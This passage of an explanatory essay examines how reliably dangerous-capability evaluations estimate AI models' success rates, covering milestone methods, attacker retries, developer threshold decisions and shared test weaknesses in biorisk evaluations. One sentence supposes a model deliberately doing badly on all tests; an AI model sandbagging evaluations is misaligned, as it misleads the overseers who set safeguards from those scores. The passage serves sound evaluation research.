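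*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo could sometimes solve. The researchers ran 100 full attempts at each task to find the real success rate. When an attempt counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were accurate, and only one of the ten real rates fell outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and seven of the ten real rates fell outside their intervals. The models had found other routes to the answer, although the researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks that suited the method.

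Expert best-of-N did worse and underestimated the probability of success on every task. Even when the expert picks the first continuation, the method gives that step a probability of one half, so ten trivial steps would reduce the estimate to about 0.1%. Both errors make a model look safer than it is, which could lead to safeguards that are too weak.

The milestone estimates also apply to one attempt, while an attacker can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a result from Phuong's team at Google DeepMind, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Phuong's team had put the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would have given an upper bound of 8.8% on that chance, so most of the apparent precision comes from the assumption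 that the model has to pass all four milestones.

The reanalysis calculated how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of success might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single milestone counts as one. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the limit is 185 tries. If the attacker keeps its progress, the limit is only 10, because four successes anywhere in the sequence are enough. Both numbers depend on the untested assumption that the model does no better in real use than from the states the evaluators prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that there is no other route to the goal, an assumption that failed in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

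### How developers decide

No large developer bases its decision on a single score. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models exceeded the thresholds on three of the four laboratory tests, and concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the models as High. It added that studies with people in real laboratories could still change the conclusion. It classified GPT-5 the same way in 2025, writing that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This approach comes close to requiring proof of safety, since doubt leads to safeguards, although OpenAI compares each score directly with its threshold.

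Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The first score is above that threshold by only 0.002, which is negligible, and Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of the model, which biases the result upwards and so towards caution. The decision did not depend on this margin, because Anthropic had already treated weaker models as able to help make known biological or chemical weapons, and it considers a model's exact position "less consequential" once the safeguards are in place.

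For the higher level, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic relied more on expert judgement. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic concluded that it was less capable and did not reach the level. Part of the evidence was a 24-hour protein design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its single attempt, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another. With one attempt against two, Fisher's exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.33, even if one model always succeeds and the other always fails. Anthropic's staff also saw Opus 5 fail by getting stuck checking its own work, which a success count does not capture.

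### Does noise in one test matter?

Developers can argue that noise in a single test matters little when they use several. Suppose each of four tests has the error rates of the 60-item example, a 23% false alarm rate for a model at 75% and an 11% miss rate for a model at 85%. If safeguards apply when at least three of the four scores reach their thresholds, and the tests' errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 4% and the miss rate to 6%.

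This calculation covers only luck that differs between tests, not weaknesses that the tests share. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, found such weaknesses in the biological tests of eight AI companies. Many of the tests consist of written questions with automatic grading, and models had quickly reached the top of most public ones. The tests hardly measure whether someone has the hands-on skill or the laboratory to carry out the work, so good results are hard to interpret, though poor results are reassuring. Some thresholds are also hard to understand. Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a weapon, and set the threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold above 100%.

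Ho and Berg still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger. Their criticism is not a reason to ignore high scores, but it means that four scores above the thresholds are much weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. Shared errors can also make every score too low, for example if a model refuses or deliberately does badly on all the tests.

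For Terra, noise in one test made little practical difference because OpenAI had already treated earlier models as High and had safeguards to build on. Noise matters more when a model may be the first to reach a new level, because the developer has to decide whether to delay the work and build protections that do not yet exist. OpenAI faced this decision when it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra.
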